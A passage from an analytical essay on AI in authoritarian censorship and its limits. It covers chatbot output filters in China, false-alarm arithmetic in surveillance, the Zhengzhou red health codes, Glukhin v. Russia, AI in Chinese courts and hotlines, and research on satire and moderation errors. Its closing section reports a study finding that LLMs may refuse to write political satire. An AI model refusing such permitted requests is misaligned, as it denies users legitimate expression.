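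The purpose is just as unclear. China Media Project describes an instruction to sort articles, not to delete them. The model ignored an article's accuracy and publisher, so a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers counted as military news alongside an alarming commentary on North Korea. Stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two different categories. This would suit a monitoring service, or a company that wanted to label articles cheaply and use them to train a smaller, faster classifier. The dataset is good evidence that somebody was using an LLM to sort political news in bulk, but weak evidence that the model removed any of it.

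Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that an LLM trained on such instructions would make state control of information much more efficient and fine-grained. His forecast is reasonable, but the dataset doesn't show how large the improvement would be.

### Filters on chatbots

Chinese companies have to censor their chatbots' answers as well as users' posts. Answers are harder to censor because nobody knows in advance what an LLM will write. The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for a security conference in February 2026. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, and put each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Over a week in March 2025,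 they asked five services (Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) each version five times, for a total of 6,000 tests. They also intercepted the traffic between the browser and the companies' servers, so they could see text that the services sent but never displayed.

The services blocked material at three points: when the user submitted a question, when the service searched the web, and when the model wrote its answer. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao were extremely consistent about which questions they refused at the start, but much less consistent about blocking answers. This is probably in part because an LLM words its answer differently each time, so a filter may catch one version and miss another. The filter also has to work while the answer is appearing on the screen, because users won't wait. In some cases nearly the whole answer reached the user's computer before the service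 replaced it with an error message.

In November 2026, AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* described asking nine AI models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then vanished.

Ablove and colleagues were struck by how dated the methods were. The services relied on filters outside the model, much like those that Chinese chat apps had used for years. Even companies that build LLMs use such filters, because training a model to refuse certain topics doesn't always work and the penalty for failure can be severe. In July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two websites to stop offering generative AI services that didn't meet the legal requirements. Pictures go through similar checks. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese LLMs with 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found that the systems censored them at several layers.

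### Ten targets in a million people

All these systems make mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services outside China, where companies have different aims, removed both too much and too little when moderating hate speech. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that such mistakes permanently limit what AI can do for a dictator. His software will flag more innocent people, who may turn against him, if he lowers the threshold, and miss more of his real opponents if he raises it.

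They give the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99% accuracy. If this means that it judges 99% of the threats and 99% of everybody else correctly, it catches about ten threats (9.9 on average) and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 999,990 people. Police who followed up every alert would find about one real target for every thousand people they investigated. The definition of accuracy matters because a system that never flagged anyone would judge 99.999% of the million people correctly.

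Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true only if accuracy stays the same. Let a be the accuracy and r the share of real targets in the population. When targets are rare and accuracy is high,

false alarms per correct alert ≈ (1 − a)/r

In their example r is 1 in 100,000, so an error rate of 1% produces 1,000 false alarms for each correct alert. An error rate of 0.001% produces one. For posts, the same formula (or an exact count, where targets are common) gives far fewer false alarms per correct alert at the same error rate, because censors ban far more than one post in 100,000.

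| What the software scans | Accuracy | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million people, 10 real targets | 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| A million people, 10 real targets | 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A million people, 10 real targets | 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A million posts, 1,000 banned | 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| A million posts, 130,000 banned | 99% | 128,700 | 8,700 | 94% |

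The last row uses the share of posts that King and colleagues found missing in 2011. They had chosen topics likely to attract censors, so the share across a whole platform would be lower.

At 99.999% accuracy, the police have only twenty people to investigate, and half of them are real targets. Better AI could therefore help the police a great deal in principle, but Anastasopoulos and Lian give good reasons to doubt that software could ever predict dissent that accurately. People change their behaviour once they learn what the software looks for, so past examples become a poor guide. Local officials also corrupt the data by hiding incidents or inventing threats to please their superiors.

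Such a system would also be hard to test. To be reasonably sure that it wrongly flags fewer than one person in 100,000, its owners would have to run it on about 300,000 people known to be harmless and see no mistakes. With only ten real targets, they could hardly measure what share it misses.

A ruler can, though, use several weaker tests in a row instead of one very accurate test. If a second check, also 99% accurate, went over the roughly 10,010 people flagged by the first, it would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 100, and a third would cut them to one. The system would still catch nearly all ten targets. This only works if the checks make unrelated mistakes, which they often won't, since a sarcastic post that fools a classifier may also fool an LLM and a tired reviewer. Still, the example suggests that the way software and people are combined matters more than the accuracy of any single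 part.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also predict "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until people rebel and then suddenly loosens it. Their main example is China abandoning its "zero-COVID" policy in December 2022, after nationwide protests. That decision was about lockdowns, and the economy was also suffering, so it is weak evidence about how censors set thresholds for speech. The yearly tightening of censorship before 4 June is more relevant, and platforms manage it routinely.

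### Why a wrong deletion is cheap

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for filtering content with predictable cues and for sorting leads for human reviewers. Their argument is strongest when the state acts against people, because a false alarm then harms the state much more.

Let D be the cost to the censor of deleting a harmless post, M the cost of leaving a banned one up, and p the chance that the post in question is banned. Deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, and leaving it up has an expected cost of pM. The censor does better to delete whenever p is greater than

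D/(D + M)

A platform that leaves up a banned post risks suspension or closure. If it deletes a harmless one, the user may be irritated or may not notice, and the platform can restore the post later. Suppose leaving up a banned post is 99 times as bad for the platform as deleting a harmless one. It should then delete anything with more than a 1% chance of being banned. In the table's fourth row, where one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a flagged post has a 9% chance of being banned. The platform would therefore delete every flagged post first and review it later, even though more than 90% of these deletions would be mistakes.

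Police can't act this way, because a wrongful arrest takes up officers and a cell, and the person's family and colleagues hear about it. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people learn from false alarms that obedience doesn't keep them safe. If a wrongful arrest harms the state as much as missing a real opponent does, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, and an alert with a 9% chance of being right would justify at most a closer look.

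Filtering mistakes harm users as well as the censor. When WeChat's filters caught neutral information about the coronavirus, the mistake hurt people who needed it. Mistakes can also frustrate a platform's users. A platform that handles 100 million posts a day and wrongly deletes 1% of them makes a million mistakes daily, and some users will get tired of it.

### Scoring people instead of posts

A system that misjudges many individual posts can still be good at identifying the people who write them. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) audited an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. They compared its decisions with those of human censors and found a "notable gap". They also tested how altered keywords affected it and whether it treated calls for collective action differently from other political threats. They concluded that its main strength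 was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, and that this complements other forms of control.

The gap doesn't prove that the software was wrong, because human censors follow instructions that change daily and don't always agree with one another. But the conclusion about profiling makes sense statistically. Suppose a poor classifier flags 5% of an ordinary user's posts and 30% of a determined critic's. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 100 posts the ordinary user collects about 5 flags and the critic about 30. If the company marks everyone with 15 or more, it will wrongly mark about one ordinary user in 7,000 and miss about one critic in 6,000. Among a million people, this produces roughly 140 false alarms instead of the 10,000 in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, without any improvement in the classifier.

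These figures are too generous to the software because they are calculated as if its mistakes were random. Someone who builds model tanks and writes about them will be flagged repeatedly for the same reason, and will look more suspicious the more he posts. Critics who say little in public will collect few flags. Still, the companies already gather the necessary records. Tencent says its system tracks users' behavior as well as their posts, gives them risk scores and increases the penalties for repeat offenders. It also offers a version that checks group chats at work. Baidu reports having helped the police in more than 100 criminal cases. Those cases concerned fraud and cybercrime, but platforms could pass political speech to the police in the same way, and a parent who had repeatedly posted lobsters might then have to explain the posts to an officer.

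## Petitions, appeals and lawful protest under automation

If the police question a parent about his cartoons, he can still, on paper, complain to the education bureau, sue the school or join a lawful protest. Automated enforcement can keep him from reaching these channels, filter his complaints, or produce a decision that he can't contest because nobody tells him the reason.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

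On 18 April 2022 four small rural banks in Henan province shut down their online banking, supposedly for an upgrade. They then refused withdrawals at the counter too, saying they were cooperating with a police investigation linked to a shareholder. Depositors from all over China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest outside the banking regulator's office.

Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, reported that depositors' health codes turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station. At the time, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter public places, and only people infected with the coronavirus, or their close contacts, were supposed to get a red one.

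Zhengzhou's party inspectors later counted 1,317 depositors with red health codes. Of these, 446 had reached the city and 871 had scanned its code from elsewhere, according to Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*. Two officials in the epidemic prevention department had made the decision to turn the codes red "without authorization" and ordered three others to carry it out, including the head of the local party's stability maintenance department and an employee of the city's big data bureau. One of the two lost his post and the other was demoted. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* pointed out that the inspectors didn't explain how the officials had obtained the banks' client lists.

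Anastasopoulos and Lian discuss the Zhengzhou case alongside people who got red codes through screening errors. But false-alarm calculations don't apply to it, because officials already had a list of names and the software only enforced their choice, at little cost. According to Soon Kueh's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*, men who intercepted petitioners on their way to Beijing in 2012 earned 200 yuan a day for each person they held back. At that rate, holding back 1,317 people would have cost about 263,000 yuan (roughly $39,000) a day. In Zhengzhou, five officials did it with a system the city already had.

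About two weeks after the inspectors announced the punishments, depositors' health codes turned red again. One depositor told Sixth Tone for *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) that about 400 of them were planning to arrive on 8 July. Nine depositors said their codes had turned red although they hadn't left their home cities. One of them called Zhengzhou's city hotline, and her code turned green within minutes. The data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade. That explanation is hard to believe because the codes changed just before a planned protest, though nine interviews can't show whether other people were affected too.

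On 10 July hundreds of depositors gathered anyway, outside a branch of the central bank. Police forced them onto buses and plain-clothes men beat them, according to witnesses quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022). The next day the regulator promised to start repaying people with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan. It may already have been preparing the payments, but the timing suggests the protest at least sped them up. The red codes had held up some protesters without stopping the protest, and the state resorted to force.

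### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

The depositors at least learned who had turned their codes red, but Nikolay Glukhin couldn't establish for certain that the police had used software against him.

On 23 August 2019 Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not include his name, but the police identified him within two days. They arrested him at a metro station on 30 August and, by his account, told him that facial recognition cameras had picked him out.

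Russian law allows a person to demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless he uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283. He appealed, arguing that the police could lawfully use such search methods only for crimes, and his was a minor administrative offence, but the appeal court upheld the conviction.

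Glukhin then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided it in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). It was hard to prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use or to show any such record to the person concerned. The judges asked the Russian government directly but got no answer. They accepted that the police had used the technology, because nobody had offered another explanation for such a quick identification and because the government had defended itself by citing the decree on metro cameras.

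The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. It called facial recognition "particularly intrusive" and said that using it on peaceful protesters could discourage others from speaking or assembling. The police could use it for any offence, however minor, and the government cited no procedure for authorising or supervising its use.

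The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not forbid police facial recognition, but it requires detailed rules and strong safeguards. Cocito (2024) summarises the court's position as considering the technology highly intrusive but "not inconsistent with fundamental rights". The ruling could do little for protesters in Russia, because the government had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022. The court could hear the case only because the events took place before 16 September 2022, when its jurisdiction over Russia ended. The ruling matters mainly to people in countries still under the court's jurisdiction, where judges can now treat a government's silence as evidence when the police keep no records.

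### Complaints that go no further

Most complaints are sent to an official without any protest, and whether they do any good depends on who reads them. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, studied this using emails leaked from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China. The department's job included monitoring online complaints and reporting them to the province. The emails contained both the reports it sent to the province and those it kept for internal use, so Pan and Chen could see what it had left out of the former.

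Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 complaints that had caused public discontent. It passed 590 of them to the province.

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
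| Wrongdoing in counties without such ties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

The ties were shared birthplaces and former jobs. The department was least likely to report problems involving the prefecture's leaders, followed by those involving officials with ties to them. It was more likely than average to report problems involving officials without such ties. These differences remained after Pan and Chen accounted for other explanations, such as how many people a problem affected and whether only the province could fix it.

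The department rarely needed to delete or invent anything. It could send the province a steady stream of genuine complaints about taxis and school safety while leaving out those about the prefecture's leaders, so the province had little reason to suspect it. The prefecture's leaders controlled the promotion of the department's head, so he had more to fear from them than from the province.

The evidence comes from one prefecture, and the province may have heard about the concealed complaints by telephone or through the police. Pan and Chen reply that other sources of information should have made concealment riskier, so it is significant that they found it anyway. They also found that most of the concealed complaints stayed online, on websites the prefecture had no power to censor, where anybody in the provincial government could have read them. By December 2016, Xi's anti-corruption campaign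 had not reached any of the prefecture-level officials accused in the complaints.

### Hotlines run by software

Chinese cities now take many complaints through a telephone hotline, 12345, and its apps. Since early 2025, many cities have added DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model, to sort them. The software extracts the key points of a complaint, categorizes it and sends it to a department. Soon Kueh reports that an official in Liaoning province told an interviewer this had cut dispatching from ten minutes to a few seconds. Guangzhou says its upgraded hotline has cut the average wait by 43% and directs calls with 97% accuracy, according to China Services Info's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*.

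The best argument for automating a formal channel is that software can relieve overworked staff, answer at any hour, and find a file without being given a gift. In 2023, Beijing's hotline received 40,000 to 50,000 calls a day, and its staff worked shifts of up to 13 hours. Many of the tasks that governments want to automate are similarly routine. The Xiamen City Data Administration's *List of Artificial Intelligence Application Scenario Opportunities* (2025) invited companies to work on 110 uses of AI, most of them tasks like filling in forms and answering questions about benefits, though a few involved surveillance or predictive policing.

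But the cities measure their own performance by how fast a complaint moves, which is weak evidence of whether anyone fixes the problem. The service is also patchy. Soon Kueh cites a university study of 36 major cities in which only 14 offered AI help on their hotline websites, and the software could file a complaint in only five of those.

Suppose a parent reports spoiled school food to a hotline. The software files the complaint under school catering and sends it within seconds to the education bureau, whose head is an old friend of the headmaster. Automation delivers the complaint faster, but to someone who may want to protect the headmaster.

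Software could stop him from hiding it if somebody above him received the original complaints. A province could have a language model read every call and every public post about a prefecture and compare them with the prefecture's own reports. In 2014 that would have taken many clerks. The comparison would probably have exposed the 61 missing complaints about the prefecture's wrongdoing at once.

A city that controls both the software and the records can hide complaints at least as easily as before, since one change to the sorting rules affects every call and clerks don't have to know about it. But hiding complaints was never much work. The department that Pan and Chen studied did it by hand, so automation saves little labour for officials hiding complaints but a lot for anyone investigating them. On balance, automation should make hiding complaints harder wherever superiors can see the raw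 data and want to. At present, each local government builds its own 12345 platform. Pan and Chen also point out that superiors may prefer not to know, so that they can plead ignorance if a scandal breaks, or may be sharing the proceeds.

Official doctrine encourages local governments to settle complaints themselves. Xi has revived the "Fengqiao Experience", a policy named after a place in Zhejiang province where officials in the early 1960s settled disputes locally and kept them away from their superiors. In August 2025 China's cabinet called for AI early-warning systems as part of national security. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) argues that AI may mainly entrench such old ideas about governing. A law university in Chongqing has designed a system for monitoring petitioners, with sensors and cameras in the places where citizens meet officials, that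 would send warnings to the police. Such a system would treat people who persistently use a formal channel as a risk.

### Police, prosecutors and courts

Ryan and colleagues found similar warnings in ordinary policing. In 2023, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district bought software that was required to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The purchasing document didn't specify what kind of gathering would merit an alarm. The alarms can go to the district's "City Brain", a control centre that combines data from cameras, sensors and emergency calls. A queue for a bakery and a line of parents outside a school gate might look much the same on camera, so officers would still have to decide which to disperse.

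Since 2019, police, prosecutors and courts in Shanghai have shared a platform called the 206 System. It checks evidence, advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest, and rates how dangerous he is to society. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but not what data or algorithm produced it, or how accurate it was. A defence lawyer can argue that his client isn't dangerous, but he can't challenge the software for wrongly treating a period of unemployment as a sign of danger, because he can't see which factors it used.

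Shanghai's prosecutors also use language models that recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the model recommends prosecuting must explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. He must do the same if the model recommends prison and he prefers probation. This reverses the usual form of human oversight, in which a person checks the machine. A tired prosecutor can avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the model, which in both examples means the harsher outcome.

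Ryan and colleagues warn that companies and officials both have reason to exaggerate what these systems do. Chinese courts were also very harsh without them. The courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, with a conviction rate of 99.7%, so software can hardly have removed much chance of acquittal, though it could make the few remaining acquittals harder to obtain.

More is at stake in civil cases, because a depositor suing a bank or a parent suing a school might actually win. In 2024 Shenzhen introduced an AI system for civil and commercial cases that covers 85 steps, from filing to the drafting of judgments. The judge decides the case, and the software flags doubtful points and drafts the judgment. The system may reduce backlogs and make rulings more consistent. Consistency was also the aim when a court in Shandong adopted sentencing software in 2006. China's Supreme People's Court insists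 that AI will only assist judges, but it also wants AI fully embedded in the judicial process by 2030, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas*. If judges accept nearly every draft, it will be hard to tell whether AI is assisting them or deciding cases itself.

### Reasons, records and appeals

Safeguards against automated decisions usually include a stated reason, a record, and a person who can change the result. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments from the United States to China. It calls accountability procedures without meaningful enforcement "symbolic safeguards". It found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, including that officials often didn't check the systems they were supposed to check.

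Henan had something like an appeal. A woman called a hotline about her red health code, and it turned green within minutes, faster than a court would have acted. But nobody told her why it had been red, so she had nothing to contest and couldn't know whether it would happen again. The punishments in June were also a safeguard, but if the red codes in July were deliberate, that safeguard failed after about two weeks.

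The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, is the fullest legal attempt to keep appeals open on online platforms. A platform that removes a post, limits its spread or suspends an account must tell users why, including which rule it says they broke and whether software found the post or made the decision. Users can appeal to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and larger platforms may not leave these appeals to software alone. Users who lose can go to court or take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

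These duties address Glukhin's and the depositors' complaint that nobody would say what had happened to them. They also cover the less visible penalties that Baidu's product offers in China, which leave a post up but let few people see it.

Users who take a moderation dispute to an independent body often win. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. That figure covers decisions by people as well as by software, and it comes from a tiny number of disputes compared with the billions of moderation decisions platforms report each year.

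People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so a platform that reverses half of the removals users appeal may have made mistakes in far fewer than half of all its removals. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them by mistake. If 20 of the 50 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 20 of the other 950, and the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, half of the appeals succeed. Only 5% of the removals were mistakes, and 30 harmless posts stay down because their writers never appealed. A platform with a low reversal rate may have accurate software, careless reviewers, or an appeal form that deters most people with a good case.

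In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals didn't appear to let users explain themselves or submit evidence. Satire and coded speech depend on context, so a user who can't explain a post has little chance of getting it restored, even if a human reviews the appeal.

The independent bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in complicated cases. That is reasonable for somebody who has lost an account with ten years of photographs, but too slow for a parent whose post called people to the school gate on Friday.

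## Satire

Satirists criticise people by making them ridiculous, and they often say one thing while meaning another. A parent who draws a headmaster eating lobster, for example, can suggest that the headmaster is stealing from the school without writing it. If the police ask about the cartoon, the parent can answer that he drew a man enjoying his dinner. The police may not believe him, but to pursue it they would have to explain why everyone in town recognises the headmaster in a drawing of a greedy man.

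Jokes also show people that others share their opinion, and a well-known Soviet joke is about this. Police arrest a man handing out leaflets in Red Square and find that every sheet is blank. "Why is there nothing on them?" they ask. "Why bother?" he says. "Everybody knows already."

The people in Kuran's theory, who hide their dislike of the government, can use jokes to test one another. Someone tells a colleague a mild joke about the queue for sausages. If the colleague frowns, the teller has risked little. If the colleague laughs and answers with a joke about the general secretary, each man knows what the other thinks, and neither can easily report the other without explaining his own part in the conversation.

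Deniability protects satirists only if the authorities want proof. Stalin's courts sent people to labour camps for telling jokes, which they treated as anti-Soviet agitation. Such cases became much rarer after his death in 1953, and by the 1970s people all over the Soviet Union were telling jokes about Leonid Brezhnev.

Chinese internet users have done something similar with parody. In October 2010 a drunk driver hit two students on a university campus in Hebei province, killing one. When guards stopped him, he reportedly shouted, "My father is Li Gang!" Li Gang was a deputy police chief in the district. Propaganda officials tried to limit the coverage, but thousands of people entered an online contest to work the line into classical poems, and others put it into song lyrics and advertisements. Taken literally, the line is harmless. In January 2011 a court sentenced the driver to six years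 in prison. The parody helped keep the case in public view, though a death in front of witnesses might have led to a conviction anyway.

### Threat or safety valve

George Orwell wrote in 1945 that "every joke is a tiny revolution", and some protest movements have used humour as a tactic. Zócalo Public Square, an American magazine, describes two of them. In Serbia, the student movement Otpor made comic stunts part of a planned campaign against Slobodan Milošević, who fell from power in 2000. In Thailand, a group called Red Sunday protested with public aerobics. Activists call this a "dilemma action", because a ruler looks weak if he allows it and foolish if he stops it. The magazine credits Red Sunday with helping its movement recover before an election victory in 2011. But Otpor also had hundreds of local chapters, and the Thai opposition had an election it could win, so neither case shows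 what humour can do without organisation.

In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen examined why Syria under Hafez al-Assad spent so much effort on a personality cult that hardly anyone believed in, which included the claim that the president was the nation's "premier pharmacist". She argued that the regime needed people only to act as if they believed, because every public performance showed everyone else that the regime could make people say ridiculous things. Jokes, cartoons and television comedies broke the pretence and let Syrians recognise that others didn't believe in the cult either.

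The regime had permitted many of those comedies. Some Syrians dismissed them as *tanfis*, or "letting out air", a way to relieve pressure. Wedeen thought a comedy could serve the regime in this way and still keep criticism alive among its viewers. Her own argument helps explain why that criticism might not lead to political change, since people who learn from a joke that nobody believes in the president can also see that everybody still obeys him.

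Scholars of Soviet jokes have mostly doubted that the jokes harmed the regime much. The sociologist Christie Davies compared them to a thermometer, which shows the temperature without changing it. The folklorist Elliott Oring suggested that jokes might even help a regime, writing that any lift in people's mood "may have been bought at the expense of real action" (quoted in *The Road to Cynicism*, 2018).

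Soviet history doesn't settle whether political jokes help bring down a regime or only reflect discontent. People told jokes for decades without rebelling, and then the system collapsed within a few years. Davies could say that the jokes had only measured discontent, and Orwell's admirers could say that they had prepared people for the end. Kuran's theory allows for a long calm before a sudden collapse, so the calm doesn't prove that the jokes were harmless to the regime.

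Comparing countries doesn't help much either. An article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, says research on political humour in Asia finds that satire spreads where governments disappoint people. It also cites young people's scepticism about their governments as one reason for the recent street protests in Indonesia and the Philippines. If disappointment produces both jokes and protests, finding them together doesn't show that the jokes caused the protests.

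### What experiments find

An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who reads the joke. Few such experiments have taken place in authoritarian states. *The Road to Cynicism* reports one from December 2016, with 573 mostly young and educated Chinese internet users. Some read two jokes about either corruption or pollution. Others read two short critical passages from Chinese newspapers on the same subjects, and a third group read nothing. The researchers then asked how willing the participants were to take part in three kinds of online activity. The table shows how much less willing the joke readers were than the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

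| Online activity | Below readers of serious criticism | Below people who read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Something citizens organise themselves | 5.4 points | 5.1 points |
| Monitoring the government's record | 4.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Reporting a problem to the government | 3.0 points (could be chance) | 1.1 points (could be chance) |

The joke readers also trusted the government less than people who had read nothing, and about as little as those who had read serious criticism. But they rated the problem as less important than the readers of criticism did, and felt less able to influence politics. The jokes lowered people's opinion of the government without making them more eager to act, roughly as Oring suspected.

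The right-hand column matters more for China, because censors often delete serious criticism and people who don't see a joke may see no criticism at all. The effects in that column are small. The experiment also had people read for about 45 seconds and then say what they would do. It avoided words such as "protest" and could not include jokes about national leaders. *The Road to Cynicism* argues that satire will harm the regime in the long run, partly because discouraged citizens stop supplying it with information. But reporting problems is the activity that supplies the most information, and the drop in reporting was small enough to be chance.

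A more basic difficulty is that every participant read the jokes alone. The main way satire might threaten a ruler is by showing people that others are laughing too, and a joke in a survey doesn't do that. The experiment is decent evidence of how a joke affects one person's mood, but little evidence of what happens when half a town forwards the same cartoon.

The other experiment suggests that satire gets people to read the news. In May 2018, Chmel, Savin and Delli Carpini (2024), in *Making Politics Attractive*, showed six short political news stories to 616 students at a Russian university. One group saw only the text, another saw it with ordinary pictures, and a third saw it with satirical memes from Lentach, a popular page on the social network VKontakte. Students who saw the memes spent 166 seconds on the stories, compared with 125 for text alone and 128 with ordinary pictures.

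Researchers often compare results like these using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The memes had an effect of 0.40 and ordinary pictures 0.03, so the humour made the difference, not just having an image. People presumably spent some of the extra time looking at the memes. But 32% of the meme group could answer a question about how a story ended, compared with 22% and 20% in the other groups, which suggests that some of them also read further. Everyone was skimming, since six stories of about 150 words each would take more than five minutes at a normal reading speed.

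The memes seemed to work best on students who already cared about politics, though the evidence for that was borderline. If so, they help informed people become better informed. The Russian and Chinese results are compatible, because someone can read more about a corrupt minister without feeling more able to remove him.

Most research on satire comes from democracies, and the larger reviews find modest effects. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022) combined 70 studies with 22,969 participants. People learned more from satirical news than from messages with no relevant information, but no more than from ordinary news. They enjoyed it more and were more inclined to dismiss it as just a joke. The review found limited evidence that satire changes people's minds. The effect was stronger for American Republicans than for other voters, and stronger for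 students than for the general public. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), which combined 33 studies with 7,469 participants, also found that satire was not more persuasive in general.

*The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (2024) concludes from six experiments with 3,139 people that humor makes satire more persuasive, but not being taken seriously makes it less so. The two effects tend to cancel out. This would matter less under censorship, where satire can reassure people who already agree with it even if it changes nobody's mind.

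Satire may also make people more cynical. *Political cynicism in the digital era*, a review of 32 studies, found that exposure to negative political content was the most consistent predictor of cynicism. But it grouped satire with attacks, extremism and misleading material, so it doesn't show how much of the cynicism comes from satire. Satire's harm to its targets looks clearer. *The Surprising Power of Satire*, a news summary of one study, reports that satire made people see its targets as less than fully human, lacking in intelligence or emotional depth. An official might therefore reasonably fear a cartoon even if it poses no danger to the regime.

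### Why software misreads satire

Some satire is hard for classifiers because nothing in the sentence is forbidden, as with the contest entries about Li Gang. Other satire is hard because it repeats what it mocks. In 2021 Facebook removed a cartoon in which a sweating figure with a Turkish flag for a face had to choose between two buttons, one labeled with the claim that the Armenian genocide was a lie and the other with the claim that the Armenians had deserved it. The cartoon ridiculed people who believe both, but it contained the hateful statement word for word, and Facebook treated it as hate speech until an independent panel told it to restore the cartoon.

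The Oversight Board's later decision *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) examines a case in which software repeated the same misjudgement many times. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted an image that imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with a book and a pencil beside him. The words on the crest translate as "Baton and Kick".

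The cartoon stayed up for 16 months. Then human reviewers at Meta, Facebook's owner, wrongly added it to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. Software converts each image in the bank into a string of data called a hash, and looks for the same hash elsewhere on Facebook. Depending on its settings, it can check new uploads, old posts or both. In January 2022 the software removed the Colombian user's post, which three people had seen and nobody had reported.

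Meta's rules required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this bank, so two people probably misread the cartoon. The software repeated their mistake on every copy it found. Meta had first treated the cartoon, which accused the police of violence, as support for criminals. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but said instead that the cartoon broke its rules on inciting violence.

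Other users who lost the same image also appealed, and 210 of the 215 appeals succeeded. In the other five, reviewers decided that the image did break the rules. Meta's system counted the successful appeals and alerted its engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank, so the software could keep removing copies that reviewers would then restore one at a time. Meta took the cartoon out only after the Oversight Board chose the case. Meta also forbade the Board to publish the total number of removals. If one user in twenty appealed, the total would have been about 4,300.

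The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that users often appeal successfully, to set time limits for doing so, and to publish how often it puts harmless material in its banks. Meta agreed in part to the first request in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, and described a "circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement after a few successful appeals. It promised to work towards time limits for every bank. It refused to publish error rates, saying that figures without context could create confusion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Colombian cartoon was a rare accident. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, had already told the Board that Meta made little information about the bank public (CDT, 2022).

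An LLM can take account of context that a hash ignores, but it may still draw the wrong conclusion. *Chumor 2.0* (He et al., 2025) tested how well ten LLMs could judge explanations of jokes from a Chinese forum known for absurd humour. The models did only slightly better than guessing, and much worse than people. They dated from 2024, and newer ones are probably much better. The jokes weren't mainly political either, so the test is better evidence of how LLMs handle Chinese wordplay and absurdity than of how they handle mockery of officials.

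Better satire detection would have opposite effects depending on who used it. Meta needed software that could recognise the police cartoon as satire and leave it up. A Chinese platform that wants to remove the lobster, or whoever reportedly told an LLM to look for political satire in the leaked dataset, needs to recognise satire to take it down.

### Asking a chatbot for a limerick

LLMs can also write satire, but they may refuse to. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It covered five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each had four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an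 institution and the government as a whole.

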